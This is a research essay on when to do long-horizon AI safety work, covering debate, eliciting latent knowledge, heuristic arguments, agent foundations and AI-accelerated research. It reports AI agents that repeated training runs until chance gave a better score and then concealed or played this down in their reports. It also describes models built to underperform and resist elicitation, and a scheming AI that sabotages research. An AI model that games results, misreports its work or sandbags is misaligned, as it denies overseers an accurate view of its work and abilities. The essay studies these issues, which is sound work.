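If each paper's support rests on a similar vote, through three levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 300 repetitions would catch a lie with 99% probability, while checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or about 970,000. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters. The proof covers only claims that break down into sturdy arguments, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety break down this way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that theorists should put learning at the centre of their work on scalable oversight.

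Debate now has more institutional support than ever. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team chose scalable oversight as its initial focus (Hilton, 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. Li and colleagues note that developers have already used a method similar to debate in large-scale training for mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Developers may therefore use debate widely to make models more capable before anyone knows whether it makes them more honest.

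### Eliciting latent knowledge (2021)

Debate relies on what a model says, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asked how to find out what a model knows when its answers may be unreliable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, published the report in December 2021. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and someone tampers with the camera so that everything looks fine. The model may represent the tampering internally, because it needs that information to predict the picture. The problem is how to train the model to report what it knows.

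This is hard because two very different models can give the same answers in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls one a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, and the other a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. If trainers can't recognise those cases, they will reward both equally.

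ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to suggest solutions. It said that for every training strategy ARC had considered, its researchers could describe a case in which the model would have the information needed for a better answer but still give a bad one.

Researchers could test simpler versions within a year. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaved like a probability of truth, so that the values for a statement and its negation added up to 1. They found it without using any correct answers. Answers based on the pattern were about 4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than the models' own answers. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the method can pick up other features instead, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

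In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Simple tests of the models' internal activity could still usually recover the right answer, but these models had no incentive to conceal it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder test cases, models that underperform when the overseer doesn't seem to know the answer and that resist attempts to elicit it.

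The original problem is still unsolved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states it formally and proves impossibility results, though it also invites experimenters to propose solutions for leading models. The 2021 report gave researchers a clear problem and led to several experiments, but these have not yet produced a method that developers can rely on.

### Heuristic arguments (2022)

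ARC's next idea was to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a case. In November 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed estimating quantities such as this failure rate with heuristic arguments, which assume that parts of a calculation are unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model does damage only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds on about one input in 30,000. If researchers know of no connection between the conditions, they estimate that both hold on about one input in 900 million. They raise the estimate if they find a mechanism that makes the conditions occur together.

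A few months later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who would soon join OpenAI's alignment team, criticised this kind of research. He thought that Christiano had made useful conceptual contributions, including the work on latent knowledge, but that heuristic arguments were an attempt to solve alignment with overcomplicated mathematics. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, rough fixes and intuition, and he expected the same of alignment. He preferred conceptual work that researchers could test on current models. One of his favourite examples was Burns and colleagues' search for a truth-like pattern, an experiment on the problem that ARC had described in 2021.

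ARC ran its first experiments on language models in 2024, about two years after the proposal. The experiments estimated how likely small models were to produce rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple random sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks and a more definite goal, which is to find, for any type of network, a method that predicts the network's average output from its weights at least as well as random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* credits this goal with the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress its author had seen since 2022.

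By 2026, a method for simple networks with random weights was outperforming sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. One ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of that kind and has spent very little time on real-world data.

Supporters of the agenda have replied to criticism like Aschenbrenner's in two ways. Some at ARC argue that a theory good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful even if the full plan failed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that someone should prepare a fallback in case existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he considers 20–30% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.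 If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning this within six to twelve months.

Aschenbrenner's criticism is still persuasive. Resolution, which is itself betting on theory, says that no non-profit theory group has yet changed how developers train the largest models. But ARC's claims are easier to test than they were in 2023, because anyone can check whether a method beats random sampling.

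### Agent foundations (2016)

Much of the early work on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Its best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in September 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the axioms already settle a conjecture, the theory therefore cannot describe a mathematician who thinks it is 80% likely to be true.

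Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents means a probability of 80%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices had a pattern of errors that such a trader could spot, the trader could profit from it without limit, so a logical inductor has to correct any such pattern. For instance, it learns to give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10% long before it can calculate the digit.

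They also proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, although it is far too slow for practical use. This confirmed the mathematics in 2016, but they couldn't test whether it would help anyone understand or control a real AI system. More than ten years later, nobody has run a decisive test.

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme and kept most of the details private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work independently.

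This doesn't show that the theory was wrong, since MIRI mainly concluded that there wasn't enough time. People who value the work disagree about how far it got. Some think ten years of agent foundations produced less than a tenth of what alignment would need. Others think this was good progress for so few people, and that the field would be in good shape if it had a hundred years. Aschenbrenner doubted that abstract work on decision theory would help at all, because he saw alignment as a machine learning problem. Resolution lists agent foundations among its areas of interest and expects some of the ideas to be useful for current language models.

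### How long the ideas waited

The table gives the time from each proposal to its first experiment of any kind, and to its first experiment with language models.

| Idea | Proposed | First experiment | First with language models | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | June 2016 | 6 months | 4 years 3 months | Confirmed, without a reliable remedy |
| Logical induction | September 2016 | None in 10 years | None in 10 years | Proved, but with no practical use |
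| Human preferences | June 2017 | Immediate | 2 years 3 months | In wide use; safety value disputed |
| Debate | May 2018 | Immediate | 5 years 6 months | Promising but mixed results |
| Latent knowledge | December 2021 | 1 year | 1 year | Unsolved |
| Heuristic arguments | November 2022 | 1 year 11 months | 1 year 11 months | Works on simple random networks |

For the five ideas that researchers have tried on language models, the median wait was two years and three months. Including logical induction raises it to at least three years and three months. Both figures are short compared with the twenty-nine years between Shor's code and Google's test of it. The two most recent ideas had the shortest waits for a language-model test, because suitable models already existed when the ideas were proposed. The waits therefore reflect when language models became good enough more than how far ahead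 of their time the ideas were.

A first experiment also settles much less in alignment than Google's test did for quantum error correction. Researchers have mostly tested debate and latent-knowledge methods on questions whose answers they could check, so both ideas still need the most important test, which is on questions researchers can't check.

These six cases are a very small, hand-picked sample. They were chosen because people still talk about them, which is the same survivorship bias that makes Mendel a poor guide to neglected papers. Someone who counted only reward gaming, preference learning and debate could conclude that early alignment ideas usually turn out well, so all six should be counted. One warning has proved correct, one method is widely used, and it is still unclear whether the other four will make AI systems safer.

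The entries for ARC's prize for ideas about latent knowledge are a less selective sample, because they include proposals that most people have forgotten. ARC received 197 entries in early 2022 and gave prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

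## How far does the historical record apply to AI safety?

Most of the alignment ideas that had to wait for stronger AI systems still lack the test that matters most. Someone who wants to defend such work can argue from the history of science:

1. Scientists sometimes recognise good work late.
2. Long-horizon safety research resembles the work that they recognised late.
3. So if people neglect this research now, or if it has produced no results, that is little reason to doubt its worth.

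The historical record supports the claim that scientists sometimes recognise good work late, but this alone doesn't show that neglected AI safety research will succeed. Papers that go uncited for their first five years very rarely become well cited later. If neglected safety research resembles neglected science in general, the record is evidence against its eventual success. Anyone who uses delayed recognition to defend it has to show, before the outcome is known, that it resembles the few neglected papers that succeeded.

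The closest historical matches to long-horizon AI safety research are ideas that went untested for years, such as the Higgs mechanism and quantum error correction. But specialists took both seriously long before the decisive experiments, so neither case justifies dismissing the opinion of colleagues who have read the work and aren't interested.

### Missing results and missing readers

Neglect and a lack of results are different kinds of evidence, but the argument from delayed recognition treats them as the same. If nobody can yet run the decisive test, good and bad ideas will both lack a result, so the lack is not evidence against an idea. But researchers can usually make some progress in the meantime, such as a proof or an experiment on a toy problem, and a lack of such progress does count against it.

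Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas are sound, and that 60% of the sound ideas and 20% of the unsound ones lead to some progress within five years. After five years, 4 sound ideas and 72 unsound ones have led to no progress. Each of these now has about a 5% chance of being sound, down from 10%, while each idea that did lead to progress has a 25% chance. Five years without progress should therefore lower a funder's confidence in an idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is unsound.

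Neglect is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on who has read the work. Some sleeping beauties may have gone unrecognized because they first reached the wrong readers. This is less likely to happen to an alignment paper, because alignment is a small field whose members read one another's work. For example, outside researchers responded to ARC's work on latent knowledge and heuristic arguments within about a year. If alignment researchers ignore an alignment paper, many of them have probably seen it and decided it wasn't worth their time.

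That makes their neglect more informative than neglect by strangers, but a small field also provides few independent opinions. Its members may share a mistaken assumption, as the chemists who dismissed Polanyi's theory did. They can also miss useful work in other fields. For example, the mathematical support for debate draws on complexity theory, a branch of computer science decades older than research on debate.

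### Work that can expire

A paper that is recognized late usually keeps most of its value. Engineers lost thirty years of use of Gallager's codes, but the codes worked just as well once they adopted them. But a safety method has to be ready before developers deploy the systems it is meant for, because a method rediscovered afterwards can't undo the harm those systems have already done.

A method that comes too late for one model may still help with the next, as long as the first does no irreversible harm. But many people support long-horizon research because they fear such harm, and the comparison with sleeping beauties is weakest in that case.

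Safety research can also become obsolete because its subject changes. Peas inherited their traits in the same way in 1900 as in 1866, so Mendel's ratios were still correct when biologists returned to them. But AI developers keep redesigning their systems. In the 1980s, many commercial AI systems were expert systems, which followed handwritten rules. A method for checking those rules would be of little use with a neural network, which has no such rules.

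Research that doesn't depend on a particular kind of system is less likely to become obsolete. Logical induction assumes nothing about how a system works inside, and debate only requires systems that can argue. Learning from human preferences began with simulated robots and later worked for chatbots. But a general theory often takes more work to apply to any particular system, and that work also has to be finished before the deadline.

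### The deadline in numbers

A simple model shows how much a deadline matters. Suppose that waits follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of recognition in the coming year is the same however long a piece of work has already waited. If the median wait is m years, the share of eventually recognised work that gets its recognition within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If the chance of recognition is constant over time and the median delay is 20 years, the probability of recognition before a deadline five years away is 1 − 2^(−1/4), or 16%. With a median of five years, the probability is 50%. These medians are illustrations, not estimates for alignment.

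| Median wait | Recognised within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 16% | 29% |
| 10 years | 19% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 years | 34% | 50% | 75% |

A median wait of 20 years is plausible for sleeping beauties. It implies an average wait of about 29 years, close to the 28-year average gap that Miura and colleagues found between a sleeping beauty and its prince. For 90% of the work to be recognised within five years, the median wait would have to be about a year and a half.

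These percentages are too high because they leave out good work that nobody ever recognises. If that were half of all good work, only 8% of the total would be recognised within five years at the 20-year median. Researchers also need time to use an idea after recognising it. If they need two years to turn it into a working method, they have to recognise it within three years to meet a five-year deadline. That lowers the share from 16% to 10% with the 20-year median, and from 50% to 34% with the shorter one.

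### Can AI find overlooked work?

AI could shorten the wait by finding papers that people have missed. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where Thomas Bloom has collected Paul Erdős's problems on a website. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, but in practice "open" meant little more than that someone had looked for a published solution and not found one.

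In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report that two of the team asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to search for solutions to the open problems. It found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten others. One solution was in a 1961 paper, in a brief remark between two theorems that even the paper's published review had overlooked. Most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

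Another solution was in a 1984 paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. It proved a more general result in different terms, so a mathematician searching for the problem's wording would probably have missed it. GPT-5 could start from the problem itself, without guessing the right search terms.

Such finds are a small share of the problems searched. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which AI worked on 700 Erdős problems and addressed 13. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports that someone had solved an Erdős problem before Erdős posed it.

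AI models also rediscover old results without recognising them. In January 2026 mathematicians credited AI with solving several Erdős problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Bubeck and colleagues describe how two researchers asked GPT-5 about a kind of error-correcting code. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof but didn't mention Noga Alon, who had posted the same proof online nearly three years earlier. When AI passes on an idea this way, people can use it without citing its author, so citations become a poorer guide to which old work was useful.

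The Erdős problems were unusually well suited to this kind of search because each question was precise and mathematicians could check an answer by reading the proof. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website popularised them. Some theoretical questions in alignment are equally precise. But if an AI model found an old proposal for keeping a highly capable system honest, nobody could tell from reading it whether it would work. AI search is most useful for finding work that people have overlooked. In alignment, that probably means results from other fields, since alignment researchers already know most of their own literature.

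### Faster progress brings both the test and the deadline nearer

AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up AI research, so that systems capable of testing an idea arrive sooner. METR studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

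Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

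Faster AI progress may help or hurt long-horizon safety research, because the time available to test an idea depends on AI capabilities rather than a fixed calendar. An idea becomes testable when AI systems reach a certain level of capability, and its deadline comes when developers deploy systems at some higher level. Faster progress brings both dates forward and shortens the time between them.

Suppose an idea will become testable after four more years of progress at the old pace, and the systems it concerns will arrive after ten. Suppose also that turning a successful first test into a method that developers use takes four years.

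| | Old pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Idea becomes testable | Year 4 | Year 2 |
| Systems arrive | Year 10 | Year 5 |
| Time between test and deadline | 6 years | 3 years |
| Method ready | Year 8 | Year 6 |

Suppose a safety method takes four years to develop and, at the old pace of AI progress, will be tested in six. If AI progress doubles in speed, the test comes in three years and the method is a year late. To be ready, safety researchers would have to do four years' work in three, which means working about a third faster. They wouldn't have to double their speed, because the old schedule had two years to spare. Without that slack, they would have to work twice as fast too.

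Some ideas can be tested only on the systems they are meant for. Whatever the pace of AI development, this leaves almost no time between the test and the deadline, unless developers hold back a finished model long enough to run the test. Outside researchers are worse off because they may not get access to a model until its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an observer who points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. If companies use these models in their own work, the deadline for some safety methods may come before the public release.

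The number of years past ideas waited is a poor guide to how long alignment ideas will have to wait. The slow progress of quantum hardware, for instance, has no bearing on how quickly AI will reach a given level of capability. Recent forecasts have been unreliable too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What else would have to speed up

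Making one part of research much faster may speed up the whole only a little. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, makes this point about AI development in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in AI comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms. For the overall rate of progress to double while computing power grows at the same rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

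Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires speeding up labour by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

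In other sciences, checking has already become a constraint. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown for 41%, and 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may overrepresent frequent AI users.

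A growing backlog could make a neglected idea wait longer, because more new ideas would compete with it for the same experiments. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, which would disadvantage unusual work. Expert attention is limited too, and alignment has few experts to follow up on AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required greater expertise.

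How quickly researchers can check alignment work depends on the kind of work. Computers can check a proof, but someone still has to judge whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system. Experiments on AI models need no animals or chemicals, so researchers can often run them faster than biologists can run theirs. But a test of debate may need human judges, and faster experiments don't help with questions whose answers nobody can check. AI systems could do some of the checking, but researchers would then need a reason to trust those systems. Plans to leave safety research to later AI have the same problem.

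Developers also have to adopt the method. Suppose the four years of work in the earlier illustration consist of one year of thinking and programming, two of experiments and checking, and one of adoption. If AI only makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the total falls to 3.1 years, slightly longer than the three-year window. If AI also halves the time for experiments and checking, the total falls to 2.1 years.

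Adoption may be the hardest part for AI to speed up, because it depends on what companies want. They quickly adopted learning from human preferences because it made their products more useful. If a method makes a system safer but also slower or more expensive, companies may not adopt it until they decide the extra safety is worth it or a government requires it.

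## Is it better to do safety research early or to wait?

Researchers who start on a safety method too late may not finish in time, but if they start too early, they may spend years on the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations on both sides in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and Ord's examples included advanced AI.

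Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may find that another risk was more serious, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. In 2014 nobody had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, so researchers couldn't study the systems that now matter most.

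There will probably be more researchers later too, and AI may do much of their work. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that if automated researchers can eventually do a year's worth of today's alignment work in a day, doing that work now gains very little. Practical alignment work can also speed up AI progress, as learning from human preferences did, and this brings the deadline closer.

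Ord still thought some work was best done early. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and training and better organisation are useful for longer if they come early. Growth matters most, because an hour spent recruiting people early could, in Ord's estimate, lead to a hundred hours of work later. He thought early work on growth or direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. Direct research can also help with both, since early results may show whether a risk is real and persuade other scientists to take it seriously.

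### When nobody knows the deadline

Ord's advice assumed a long wait. He cited a survey of experts whose median estimate gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. In *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026), his own median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. The expected date has hardly moved in the twelve years since he gave the advice, so much less time remains before it.

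Ord now argues that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. One commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. By that estimate, the same project keeps about half its value, still a much smaller loss than the tenfold reduction Ord attributed to nearsightedness.

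An early deadline also changes who can help. If AI arrives late, many future researchers can work on making it safe, but if it arrives soon, only today's researchers can. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model that compares an extra unit of work on two problems. Problem S is making AI safe if it arrives within twenty years, and problem L is making it safe if it arrives in the fifty years after that. The ratio of their values is

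v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work it will receive before the deadline. The last term assumes that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work therefore adds a tenth as much to that chance if the problem will receive ten times as much work.

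Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on early AI came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely. In a second model, work done now attracts more work in proportion, as Ord's growth argument suggests. This model replaces the last two terms with the ratio of work already done on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3. The product is then 0.66, so work on the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable.

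These results depend heavily on the estimates. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. The median of 0.22 is also out of date. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the fifty years after would replace it with 1. If nothing else changes, this raises the results to 15 and 3, so both models favour preparing for early AI. But the other estimates have probably changed too, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also questions whether work aimed at early AI makes more difference than work aimed at later AI.

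Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that unforeseen events can ruin long-term preparations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues that funders should probably spend more now, named the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation went bankrupt in November 2022, and researchers who had been counting on the foundation's money didn't get it.

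### Work that has to be done in order

Some research takes a long time however many people work on it. Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind logical induction, illustrates this with an imaginary alignment problem that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and do them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Finishing all 900 person-years of divisible work in a way that brought dangerous AI two years closer would make success impossible, because only 24 years would be left for the 25-year pieces.

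Soares thinks that alignment needs a lot of this serial work, because a field may have to replace its basic concepts several times before anyone can state the problem properly. He has also found that talented newcomers tend to start their own research directions, so they do little to speed up existing ones. But new directions can still help. If twenty directions each have an independent 5% chance of leading to a solution within ten years, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

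Critics reply that Soares draws his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineers often make rapid progress when more people join them, as in wartime. Soares answers that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem. The disagreement is mostly about how much of alignment still needs new concepts. Of all his considerations, Ord was least sure about serial work, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

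Suppose one research question takes ten steps, each lasting a year and depending on the one before, and another splits into a hundred independent parts, each taking one person a year. If the deadline is three years away, nobody can get past the third step of the first question, but 34 people can finish the second. If the deadline is fifteen years away, researchers have to start the first question within five years, but they could leave the second until the final year if a hundred people were available by then.

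AI changes these figures by shortening each step:

| Time per step or part | Time for ten steps | Steps done in 3 years | Latest start for a 15-year deadline | People needed to do 100 parts in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 years | 3 | Year 5 | 34 |
| 6 months | 5 years | 6 | Year 10 | 17 |
| 3 months | 2 years 6 months | All 10 | Halfway through year 13 | 9 |
| 1 month | 10 months | All 10 | Early in year 15 | 3 |

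Adding AI workers doesn't by itself shorten the steps. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. If a one-year step consists of nine months of thinking and three months of experiments, AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts it to 3.9 months. Ten such steps take 39 months, three months past the three-year deadline.

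Starting serial work at once changes the outcome less often than one might expect. Suppose a project has ten steps that must be done in order, the deadline is in three years, and AI takes over after two. If people start now, they finish two steps and leave eight for AI to do in the last year. If they wait, AI has to do all ten in that year. The head start makes the difference only if AI needs between 1.2 and 1.5 months per step. If AI is faster, it can finish without the head start, and if it is slower, it fails even with it.

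This assumes AI can do every step equally well. A head start is worth more if people use it for the steps AI does badly, or to make sure AI works on the right question.

### Unfinished agendas as instructions for AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research can be useful even if people have no hope of finishing it in time. Once AI can do research, people can direct it to continue an unfinished agenda, rather than relying more on its own judgement of what is worth pursuing. The better they understand the agenda, the better they can direct the AI. Nesov thinks the argument applies especially to agent foundations, and less to methods that researchers may be able to use soon, such as studying what happens inside language models.

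A neglected agenda could stay neglected even when AI is able to finish it, because someone still has to choose to use it. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI companies are unlikely to give their automated researchers an agenda that the companies' leaders don't respect, so the people behind it need to make it credible first. John Wentworth thought that outside researchers could use the public models, but others pointed out that companies have far more computing power and may stop releasing their best models.

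Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on current systems, and a flawed agenda could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, because Nesov's argument gives theorists a reason to continue what they were already doing. The argument shows that unfinished work can have some value, but it would apply to almost any agenda, so it doesn't help choose between them. A clear account of the problem, the failed attempts and what would count as a solution would help an AI much more than a half-finished proof whose purpose only its author understands.

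### Handing alignment research to AI

The case for waiting depends on whether people can trust the alignment research that AI produces. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, examines what that would take. Carlsmith's goal is AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent, and people could still supervise it. Carlsmith argues that building such AI should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and is probably much easier.

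Developers could fail to reach this goal even with sufficiently capable AI. The AI might be scheming, meaning deliberately working against its developers to gain power, and might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. There may also be too little good alignment research to train it on, or developers may not put in the effort. Even if the AI does excellent work, there may not be enough time or computing power to finish before more dangerous systems arrive. Carlsmith therefore thinks slowing the development of more capable AI would still be very important.

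Carlsmith spends most time on the problem of checking the results, which arises even if the AI isn't scheming. He distinguishes research by how people can judge it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers can test an interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, because people can only think and argue about whether an idea is right. It includes new theories of agency and proposals that nobody can yet test, and he gives the early work on debate as an example.

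Research that makes AI more capable usually has numbers and experiments to guide it, so AI may become good at it before becoming good at conceptual alignment research. People still disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is hard even to say what AI should imitate. But companies want AI to do many other jobs whose results are hard to judge, and the methods they develop for those jobs might also work for alignment.

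Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, AI could run many experiments on scalable oversight, or study whether a model that behaves honestly on questions people can check also behaves honestly on questions they can't. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce trustworthy AI researchers without major conceptual breakthroughs.

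Much of today's conceptual research can wait if he is right. But if he is wrong, people will have relied on AI for the work they are least able to check, which includes a lot of long-horizon safety research.

### What AI agents have managed so far

Recent tests give some idea of how close AI is to taking over research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to run the model, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

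The agents did all the engineering themselves, which 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faults in their computing setup. But the authors clearly rejected the agents' two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

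An agent that gives up an ambitious idea after one weak test would be poorly suited to take over a long-horizon research agenda, because such ideas often look unpromising at first. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the problems recurred.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a more definite measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but only 15% after adjusting for the slowdown in training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance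 produced a better score, and they concealed or played this down in their reports.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, already knew about the human technique and still didn't fully match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. This matters for Nesov's argument because an unfinished agenda gives an AI ideas but can't make it carry them out well. *Into the Unknown* (2026) proposes a benchmark closer to the handover Nesov has in mind. In this benchmark, agents work on open scientific problems in a direction supplied by the scientist who wrote the original paper.

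Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including an alignment research task that involved training a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one. Results are mixed on shorter and more varied work. OpenAI reports that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects.

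These results fit Carlsmith's distinction between research that is easy to check and research that isn't. They don't show that AI will remain poor at open-ended research. Companies released more capable models within months of both main tests, and Owen and Bye call the recent progress exceptionally fast. But someone who postpones conceptual research today is relying on AI to develop an ability it didn't show in these tests, and on people to recognise good work when AI produces it.

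### What to start now

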